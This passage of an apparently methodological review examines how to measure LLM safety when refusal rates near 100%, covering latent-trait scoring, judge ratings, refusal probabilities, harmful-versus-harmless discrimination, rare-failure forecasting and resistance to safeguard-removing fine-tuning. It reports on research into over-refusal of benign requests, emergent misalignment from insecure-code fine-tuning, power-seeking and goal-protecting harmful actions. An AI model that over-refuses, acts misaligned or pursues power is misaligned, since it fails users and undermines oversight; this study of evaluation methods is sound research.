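Spagliardi and colleagues show that θ can differ widely among models with similar percentages. On Anthropic Red Team, the 67 models above 95% had values of θ from 1.19 to 6.06. But the test has only 1,000 prompts, so a score of 99.9% means a single failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.56%. Log-odds and θ both become imprecise near 100%, so a wide spread of estimates can exaggerate how well the test separates the best models.

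Because some prompts are so much more informative than others, a short test can sometimes replace a long one. Spagliardi and colleagues chose each prompt according to the model's earlier answers, and six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts were enough to rank held-out models much as the full test did (a correlation of 0.91). Such a short test would help with monitoring many checkpoints. But a test that ranks very different models roughly correctly may be too imprecise to measure an interaction, which is a difference between differences.

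### Is safety one attribute?

A single θ makes sense only if one trait accounts for the answers. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, whose prompts are direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They fitted models with one or more latent traits to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the remaining 20%.

The best one-trait model assigned the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%. A model with a separate trait for each type of prompt raised this to 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mainly on what a model memorised, not on whether it recognises harm. Without the copyright prompts, separate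 traits still raised the typical probability, but only by about one percentage point.

They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated θ were not equally likely to pass 13 of the 398 prompts. When they matched models on a separate estimate for each type of prompt, only one such prompt remained. This suggests that the single θ combined different behaviours, although the separate estimates could also have hidden real differences between the developers' models.

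Pooling different behaviours can create an interaction in log-odds, just as pooling easy and hard prompts can. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are about copyright and half are about weapons, and every model starts at 50% on both. Data filtering raises only the copyright half to 98%, and preference training raises only the weapons half to 98%. The overall rates are 50% with neither factor, 74% with either one and 98% with both. The interaction is zero in percentage points but +1.80 in log-odds, so the factors appear to have a strong synergy even though they never affected the same prompt. Reporting the two halves separately would avoid this mistake.

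Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's θ on each of their eight benchmarks, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlated scores. For the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

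Models that scored well on HarmBench tended to score poorly on OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models on answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation was between −0.67 and −0.77). Averaging these tests into one safety score would cancel out some of the differences in how strictly models refuse.

The third factor is less certain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" traits as a robust conclusion, because their statistical criteria conflict on whether there is a third. The third factor may also be partly an artifact of how they detected refusals. Of the eight benchmarks, they scored only the two that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, by matching strings of text instead of using a trained judge or classifier.

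In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional. Models that refused one category of harm generally refused the others. The largest factor was 7.37 times as strong as the next, well above their threshold of 3. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

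The studies mostly agree once we allow for what they tested. Zhang and colleagues used only harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found a strong common trait for harmful requests, with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlating at 0.89. They found other traits when they added truthfulness and over-refusal. Stewart and colleagues used a stricter test, since a secondary trait can improve predictions even when it is much weaker than the main one.

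The evidence for one dimension across languages is limited because the 61 configurations came from 16 base models, many of them repeated with different sampling settings. The result may also reflect a large gap between one model family and the rest, which can by itself produce a dominant factor. Grok configurations failed on up to 28.1% of prompts, while no GPT, Claude or DeepSeek configuration failed on more than 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues checked whether high refusal rates had inflated their result and concluded that they had not.

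Even with one dimension, languages can also differ in safety. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although safety is usually expected to be worst in languages with little training data. If a researcher pools languages, a training factor that helps mainly in English could therefore appear stronger or weaker depending on the mix of prompts.

### Does a latent score cure false interactions?

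Psychologists have proposed item response theory as a remedy for false interactions. In 1996, Susan Embretson used simulations to show that total test scores can produce interactions in factorial experiments when the latent trait has none, especially if the test is too easy or too hard for the people taking it. Estimates of the latent trait from item response theory were less prone to this error. Kang and Waller reached a similar conclusion in 2005 for regressions with a product term.

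The remedy works less well when nearly every answer is safe. Suppose four models have true θ values of 0 with neither factor, 1 with A, 1 with B and 2 with both, so A and B do not interact on the θ scale. The models answer 100 easy prompts, all with a = 1 and b = −3, and refuse at exactly their expected rates of 95.3%, 98.2%, 98.2% and 99.3%. A raises the refusal rate by 2.9 percentage points without B and by 1.1 with it.

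To estimate θ, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combine the answers with a prior assumption that θ follows a standard normal distribution. The prior keeps the estimate finite even if a model refuses everything, but it also pulls high values towards zero, most strongly where the prompts provide little information. When the method is applied to the four models, A appears to add 0.67 to θ without B and 0.37 with it. This is a false interaction of −0.30, even though the method uses the correct curve and difficulties.

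With 100 prompts of difficulty b = 1, the same calculation gives effects of 0.96 and 0.94, so the false interaction almost disappears. Most of the improvement comes from the harder prompts. Dropping the prior would remove the pull towards zero, but any model with a perfect score would get an infinite estimate of θ.

A more fundamental objection is that the analyst partly chooses the latent scale. The logistic curve is an assumption, and even if it predicts every answer well, scales other than θ also fit. For example, the analyst can replace each model's θ with e^θ and each prompt's difficulty b with e^b. If every prompt has a = 1, the odds of a safe answer equal the model's new score divided by the prompt's new difficulty. This is an equally natural definition of safety, since a model with twice the score has twice the odds of answering any prompt safely.

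On the new scale, the four models score 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, and the interaction is +2.95 instead of zero. Both scales give exactly the same predicted probability for every answer, so no number of prompts or models can show which is right. A researcher who reports "no interaction in θ" is making a claim about log-odds, adjusted for differences between prompts. That claim is useful if log-odds suit her question, but it does not establish that the factors work independently.

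Order reversals appear on both the θ and e^θ scales, because e^θ rises whenever θ does. The latent score therefore helps most with fair comparisons across prompts of different difficulty, and least with deciding whether a removable interaction is real.

### Released models and trained models

Four trained models are far too few to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of hundreds of prompts. Even with well over a hundred models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the estimates unstable. They split the models into two halves and used one half to select the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination when the item parameters were estimated without a prior, and 68% with one.

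In practice, then, a researcher would have to take the item parameters from a study of released models. This assumes that prompts have the same relative difficulty for her models, which a training factor can easily violate. For example, filtering documents about weapons from the pretraining data may make responses to weapons prompts much safer but leave responses to fraud prompts unchanged. A single θ would represent this as a general increase in safety. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that item parameters are specific to the set of models used to estimate them.

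She can check part of this with a person-fit statistic, which measures how unlikely a model's pattern of answers is given its θ. A model that fails easy prompts but passes hard ones fits badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the statistic to look for models instructed to be especially cautious. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it flagged 90% of runs in which the caution applied to only one category of harm, but only 35% of runs in which it applied to every prompt. The statistic is therefore better at detecting a training factor that changes answers to some kinds of prompts than one that changes answers to all of them.

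None of these studies assigned training factors to models. The released models differ in size, data, training methods and developer, and models from one developer often share much of their training, so a correlation across them does not show the effect of changing one factor. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, but a particular intervention might still improve responses to both. Finding a single trait across released models also does not imply that data filtering and preference training both act through it.

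The models compared also differ more than those in most training experiments. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it could not distinguish, 24 were versions or size variants from the same developer, which are the pairs most like two models that differ in a single training factor. The models in those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Some of that disagreement is noise, because a model does not always repeat its own answers, but it shows how much the answers of models with a shared θ can differ.

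## Alternative outcome measures and what each can separate

A researcher who finds that all four of her models have refusal rates near 100% can use five criteria to choose another measure. The measure should leave room for every model, including the one trained with both factors, to score higher or lower. There should be a reason for using its scale, so that it is meaningful to say two effects add up on it. Its results should be consistent when she repeats the test and when she repeats the training. Someone should have checked it against how models actually behave. Finally, it should be able to show an order reversal or joint necessity, which do not depend on the outcome scale.

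None of the seven measures below passes all five tests, but their weaknesses differ.

### Harder prompts

The simplest change is to use prompts on which the models make more mistakes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several public sets of harmless requests. The models refused at most 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set designed to provoke mistakes.

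With harder prompts, the outcome is still refusal, so it measures behaviour directly. They can also make it possible to show joint necessity, by lowering the single-factor refusal rates enough for the basic test to succeed.

However, harder prompts may measure something different. *RefusalBench* contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task for an ordinary human protein, then a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and then a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The third request in each set is "dual-use", meaning that it describes legitimate research but the answer could also help someone cause harm. Another 15 prompts are openly harmful requests.

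Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of the openly harmful prompts and 17.0% of the dual-use requests, and Nemotron 3 Super refused 89.3% and 6.8%. GPT-5.4 Mini did the reverse, refusing 10.7% of the openly harmful prompts and 42.1% of the dual-use requests, even though the openly harmful ones should be easier. Scoring may explain part of this reversal, because a phrase-matching program graded the openly harmful set, while three judge models graded the dual-use set and also counted indirect refusals. But direct refusals alone make up 27.2% of GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use answers, still above its refusal rate on the openly harmful prompts.

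So the dual-use requests differ from the openly harmful ones in more than difficulty. Data filtering might matter mostly for requests that depend on technical detail, and preference training for requests that are plainly malicious. Switching from one set to the other could then change the measured interaction for reasons unrelated to ceiling effects. The same caution applies to the training-like cues in *Conditional misalignment*. Reporting results for the harder prompts alongside those for the original prompts is safer than replacing the originals.

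Harder prompts also leave the choice of scale open, because an interaction in percentage points can change sign with difficulty alone.

### Graded harm scores

A refusal rate does not distinguish partial help from full help. On dual-use requests in *RefusalBench*, 64.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's responses helped but left out substantial parts and said so. DeepSeek R1 did this in 36.2% of its responses and never refused outright. A judge model can give such answers an intermediate score.

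In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used graded scores to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code. The fine-tuned models then completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated every completion from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned).

Their GPT-4o results show how much a refusal test can miss. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the model trained on insecure code refused 98.1% and the one trained on secure code refused 99.0%. On the sentence completions, they averaged 77.0% and 90.4% of the maximum score. On a test of deception, their accuracy differed by 23.1 points.

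An analysis of graded scores can use their average or the share of responses that score below a cut-off. Schreiber and Goldstein compared the two on 23 combinations of a model and a random seed, counting a score below 3 as misaligned. Both methods detected misalignment in the same seven combinations. After a correction for running 23 tests, averages detected it in six and shares in five, and the two methods agreed on 22 of the 23.

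This is reassuring about simple effects, meaning whether insecure code makes a given model worse, but not about interactions. In the opening example of four models, A raises refusals on all three scales, with and without B, but the interaction still depends on the scale.

The study's closest result to an interaction is that insecure code tended to do more damage to larger models. This held on both measures, with a correlation of 0.67 for averages and 0.76 for shares. But there were only 13 models, their sizes were not experimentally assigned, and Schreiber and Goldstein concede that the two largest effects could account for the result.

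When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 completions again, 94% of its scores were identical, but its agreement with a second judge model was only moderate (0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A judge's scores can be consistent but still wrong. Results also vary between training seeds. Insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 3.06 points with one seed and by 4.42 with the other. This 1.36-point gap is a difference between two effects, as an interaction is, but it arose without a second training factor.

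The graded scale has little justification, and rounding and the cap at 10 can create the false interactions described earlier. To look for joint necessity, the researcher must first decide which scores count as safe, which turns the graded score back into a rate.

### The model's own probability of refusing

From a model's next-token probabilities, a researcher can compute the chance that it starts its answer with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a list of refusal openings, multiplies the token probabilities within each opening, and adds up the results:

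P(refuse) = Σ P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Refusal probabilities can separate models that are tied at the ceiling. Two models that both refuse 100 prompts out of 100 might have refusal probabilities of 99% and 99.99%, which a researcher can read off without sampling answers. Log-odds show this difference better than log probabilities, which cannot rise above zero and so have a ceiling of their own. Between these two models, the log probability goes from −0.01 to −0.0001, while the log-odds go from 4.6 to 9.2.

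The probability that a model opens with a refusal phrase predicts only loosely whether its full answer is a refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B with full answers to 11,000 prompts, which a language model and human reviewers had labelled. The phrase appears in about 88% of the refusals. Its log-probability is higher for a randomly chosen refused prompt than for a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

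*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) reports much better numbers. It used the probabilities of all possible first tokens, or of the top 20 where a provider reveals no more, to sort about 3,000 chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation. For refusals, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was between 0.987 and 0.999 in seven models. But chats were labeled "refusal" if they ended in a harmful request, whether or not the model refused it, so the scores show that first tokens distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Most of the labels may well be right, because the requests were blatant. However, Llama-3.2-3B, one of the seven models, failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts in the more varied set used in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

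Kainan and Zychlinski also found that some of the refusals were replies to ordinary requests in which the user had forgotten to attach the text to summarise or translate, so the opening "I can't" does not separate unwillingness from inability. For reasoning models, they inserted an empty reasoning block so that the next token would begin the answer. This measures how the model responds when it skips its reasoning, which is not how people normally use it.

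Searching for refusal phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compares this method with a judge's verdicts. For GPT-5 mini, the refusal rate is 32.8% by phrase search and 20.9% by the judge, because the model often opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. For Claude Opus 5, it is 7.0% by phrase search and 11.5% by the judge, because the model words refusals conversationally.

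Differences in wording are a particular problem when the second factor is preference training, which can change how a model phrases a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) needs only the token "I" for Llama-3.1-8B, but both "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B. Suppose A raises the true refusal probability on some prompt from 50% to 95%, with or without B. Suppose also that B changes only the wording, so that half of all refusals no longer start with the listed phrase. The phrase has a probability of 50% with neither factor, 95% with A alone, 25% with B alone and 47.5% with both. In log-odds, A adds 2.94 without B and 1.00 with it, which produces a false interaction of −1.95.

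A researcher can avoid this by checking the openings against full answers separately for each of her four models. This gives her a refusal probability for every prompt on every model, which the probabilistic version of the joint-necessity test requires. She would also see any order reversal.

### Comparing responses in pairs

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still prefer one of them. The Bradley–Terry model turns such preferences into a score u for each model, so that the chance of the judge preferring model i to model j is

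1/(1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j))).

The difference between two models' scores is therefore the log-odds that the judge prefers the first to the second. If the judge prefers the model with only A to the model with neither factor 73% of the time, A adds 1.0 to the score without B. If it prefers the model with both factors to the model with only B 62% of the time, A adds 0.5 with B, so the interaction is −0.5.

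These scores have no natural zero. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) points out that adding a constant to all of them leaves every comparison unchanged. The lack of a natural zero doesn't matter for an interaction, because the constant cancels.

Pairwise data also let the researcher test how the model relates scores to preferences, which she cannot do with four refusal rates. Suppose the judge prefers A only to neither factor 88.1% of the time, and both factors to A only 88.1% of the time. A logistic model adds the two log-odds, 2 and 2, and predicts that the judge will prefer both to neither 98.2% of the time. A model based on normal distributions predicts 99.1%. With several thousand comparisons, the researcher can tell which prediction is closer. She still cannot show that the scores u are the only possible scale, because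 e^u fits equally well, as e^θ did in item response theory.

The best evidence that paired judgements work past saturation comes from tests of capabilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity that the best earlier models had all answered correctly. It gave judge models only correct solutions to these questions and tried to predict from their judgements how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The mean squared error was 0.26 when the judge compared solutions in pairs and 1.01 when it scored them one at a time. Assigning every new model the average ability of the earlier ones gave an error about 5.3 times that of paired judging.

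In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat that simple average in four of ten periods. Judgements calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which solved problems in a new way. A training factor that changes the style of answers could similarly mislead a judge.

No comparable result exists for safety in this study, and there is reason for doubt. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) had clinicians choose between two medical answers and rate both for safety and accuracy. When a clinician preferred the answer they had rated less safe or less accurate, the paper reversed the preference before fitting its Bradley–Terry model. A judge comparing two refusals may likewise reward politeness. If the refusals are interchangeable, the judge can only guess, and all differences shrink towards zero.

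Testing for an interaction requires a stricter reliability check than researchers usually make, because an interaction depends on the distances between scores, and these can change considerably while the ranking stays the same. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, leaving out any one prompt template or reversing the order of the options barely changed the ranking of items (a rank correlation of at least 0.96), but this doesn't show that the distances were stable.

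Pairwise preferences make an order reversal easy to see. In a reversal, the judge prefers responses from the model trained with only factor A to those from the model trained with neither factor, but prefers responses from the model trained with only factor B to those from the model trained with both. Pairwise preferences cannot establish that both factors are necessary for safety, because a preference does not show whether either response was safe.

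### Harmful and harmless requests together

A model can refuse harmful requests more often because it recognises them better, or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. Researchers also need the refusal rate on harmless requests to tell these explanations apart.

Youden's J is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. It is 1 when a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 when it refuses both equally often. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests but had a J of 0.038, while Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and had the highest J, 0.787.

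Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two explanations with a model. Each request has some apparent harmfulness, normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests, and the model refuses above a threshold. Let z convert a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones. Then

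d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two kinds of request. The criterion, c, is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

In the invented example below, A lowers the criterion by 0.5 and B raises d′ by 1, and neither changes the other's effect.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | Criterion | Youden's J |
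|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| A only | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| B only | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Both | 97.7% | 15.9% | 3 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| Interaction | −4.8 points | −5.8 points | 0 | 0 | +0.01 |

When only harmful requests are tested, A and B seem to have identical effects and to interfere with each other. Testing harmless requests as well shows that A only makes the model more reluctant to comply. Adding A lowers J even though discrimination is unchanged, so J combines changes in discrimination and reluctance, which d′ and c measure separately.

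Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models under 24 kinds of system prompt. The average criterion was 0.302 under prompts that told the model to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 under prompts that told it to answer directly, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Prompt type accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the criterion left unexplained by the other factors, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′. Researchers who tested only harmful requests could have mistaken a general reluctance to answer for better judgement.

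A researcher could measure her trained models better by also varying the system prompt, even though it is not a training factor. A single pair of refusal rates gives the right d′ only if harmful and harmless requests have the same spread. Suppose the spread is twice as large for harmful requests. Lowering the threshold can then move the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 84.1% and 15.9% to 93.3% and 50%, and d′ drops from 2 to 1.5 although only reluctance has changed. If she tests each of her four models under several system prompts, she can plot harmful against harmless refusals as a curve. A model whose curve lies above another's throughout discriminates better, whatever the spreads are.

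Perfect scores remain a problem because z is infinite at 100%. A common correction, which *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) also uses, adds half a refusal and half a non-refusal, as Firth's method does for log-odds. The largest possible d′ therefore again depends on the size of the test. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests. If half of 30 requests are harmful, a flawless model would get a d′ of 3.7. On the 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests they gave the other ten models, it would get 6.0.

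In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use request, but refusals of benign requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, so J fell from 0.671 to 0.234. A change in reluctance alone could have produced this drop, which the paper calls a loss of discrimination. If the true refusal rates on dual-use requests were 99.5% for Opus 4.5 and 99.99% for Opus 4.7, the two versions would have almost the same d′, and Opus 4.5 would still have had a 31% chance of a perfect score on 235 independent answers. Users with legitimate requests are worse off either way, but the two explanations imply different effects of training.

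J also depends on the choice of harmful requests. Replacing the dual-use prompts with the openly harmful ones raises Nemotron 3 Super's J from 0.064 to 0.889 and lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.379 to 0.064.

Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the trained model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on one set of harmless requests, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. An experimenter who cannot switch off such a filter may wrongly attribute its refusals to training.

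### Estimated chances of rare failures

If every model passes every prompt, one response is to run more prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far this can go. Suppose the failure rate is either p or some fraction r of p. After n independent prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by the factor

((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ.

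Suppose a model with B fails on 0.1% of prompts, and we want to know whether adding A halves that rate. If the model with both has no failures on 520 prompts, that result multiplies by 0.77 the odds that its rate is still 0.1% rather than 0.05%. This is hardly any evidence, since a factor of 1 would be none. Shifting the odds twentyfold would take about 6,000 prompts without a failure. If the rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure shift the odds twofold and 457 shift them tenfold, so Kaur rejects the view that benchmarks prove nothing. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a result with no failures cannot shift the odds even twofold once the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

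The formula also shows that harder prompts reduce the number needed. If they raise the two candidate rates from 0.1% and 0.05% to 10% and 5%, 56 clean prompts distinguish the two rates as well as 6,000 did before. All these figures are for a single model, and an interaction requires comparing four.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour rather than relying on clean results. They do this either from many sampled answers or from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. Most of these probabilities are tiny. When they convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given value falls roughly in a straight line among the highest values. They extend this line to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is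 to produce the behaviour.

For example, suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a billion, and 1 in 1,000 has at least one in a million. If the trend is a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds, so the worst prompt in a million should fail about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions and seeking power, and the method worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used to fit it. That is a stronger link to deployment than most safety scores have. The scale also makes practical sense because a developer with millions of users needs to know how many failures to expect.

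The main weakness of these forecasts for measuring interactions is their imprecision. In the example, if the value for 1 prompt in 1,000 were two in a million instead of one in a million, the forecast would double to 3.6%. An interaction combines four such forecasts, each with its own error. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that assumption fails if users become more inventive.

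A large order reversal could show up in the forecasts, but joint necessity could not, because the single-factor refusal rates are far too high to pass the basic test for it.

### How much further training a safeguard withstands

A researcher can measure how well safeguards survive fine-tuning by training each of her four models further on the kind of material the safeguards target and counting the steps until the unwanted ability returns. Two models with identical scores at the start can take very different numbers of steps.

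In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. These models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had generally withstood no more than a few dozen steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a later form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. Filtering could not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but circuit breaking helped. No combination withstood an attack that used both further training and such prompts.

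Each defence covers a different route, as in the earlier example of two gene variants. Both are necessary against an attacker who can choose either route, even if neither changes how the other works.

Each step takes the attacker time and computing power, so a count of steps has a concrete meaning that points on a harm scale lack. But the test has to stop after some number of steps, which creates a new ceiling. Suppose the unwanted ability returns after 20 steps with neither factor, 60 with later training only and 6,000 with filtering only, and has not returned after 10,000 steps with both. If the effects added up, the ability would return after 6,040 steps with both factors, so the interaction on that scale is positive by at least 3,960 steps. If the effects multiplied, it would return after 18,000, so the researcher would need a longer test to tell whether the interaction on that scale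 is positive or negative.

The count also depends on the attacker's data and learning rate, and on how much ability must be recovered to qualify as a return. A researcher can treat attacks like prompts, trying many and recording how many only the model with both factors withstands. The link to refusals is indirect, because *Deep Ignorance* measures whether a model has knowledge related to biological threats, and a model can lack that knowledge without ever declining a request.

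The table applies the five tests, with order reversals and joint necessity in separate columns.

| Measure | Room in all four models | Reason for the scale | Reliability | Link to behaviour | Order reversal | Joint necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Yes, if chosen well | Counts refusals, but depends on the prompts | Good with many prompts | Direct, though perhaps a different behaviour | Yes | Yes, if single-factor rates total under 100% |
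| Graded harm scores | More than refusal rates, but capped | Weak: steps may be unequal | Moderate between judges; varies between training runs | Judge reads the whole answer | Yes, if the spread of scores is similar | Only with a cut-off for "safe" |
| Probability of refusing | Yes, in log-odds | Chance of a refusal | No sampling noise, but sensitive to wording | Loose in one model checked against full answers | Yes, if wording is stable | Yes, prompt by prompt, after checking full answers |
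| Pairwise comparison | Yes, unless responses are interchangeable | Log-odds of a preference, partly testable | Stable rankings; distances less certain | Shown for capabilities, not safety | Yes | No |
| Harmful and harmless requests together | Partly: perfect scores still hide differences | Separates discrimination from reluctance if the normal model holds | Poor in small tests and at 100% | Direct | Yes | No |
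| Chances of rare failures | Yes | Failures to expect in deployment | Sensitive to a few extreme prompts | Forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries | Only if large | No |
| Further training withstood | Yes, until the test stops | Cost to an attacker | Depends on the attack | Direct for tampering, indirect for refusals | Yes | Yes, across many attacks |
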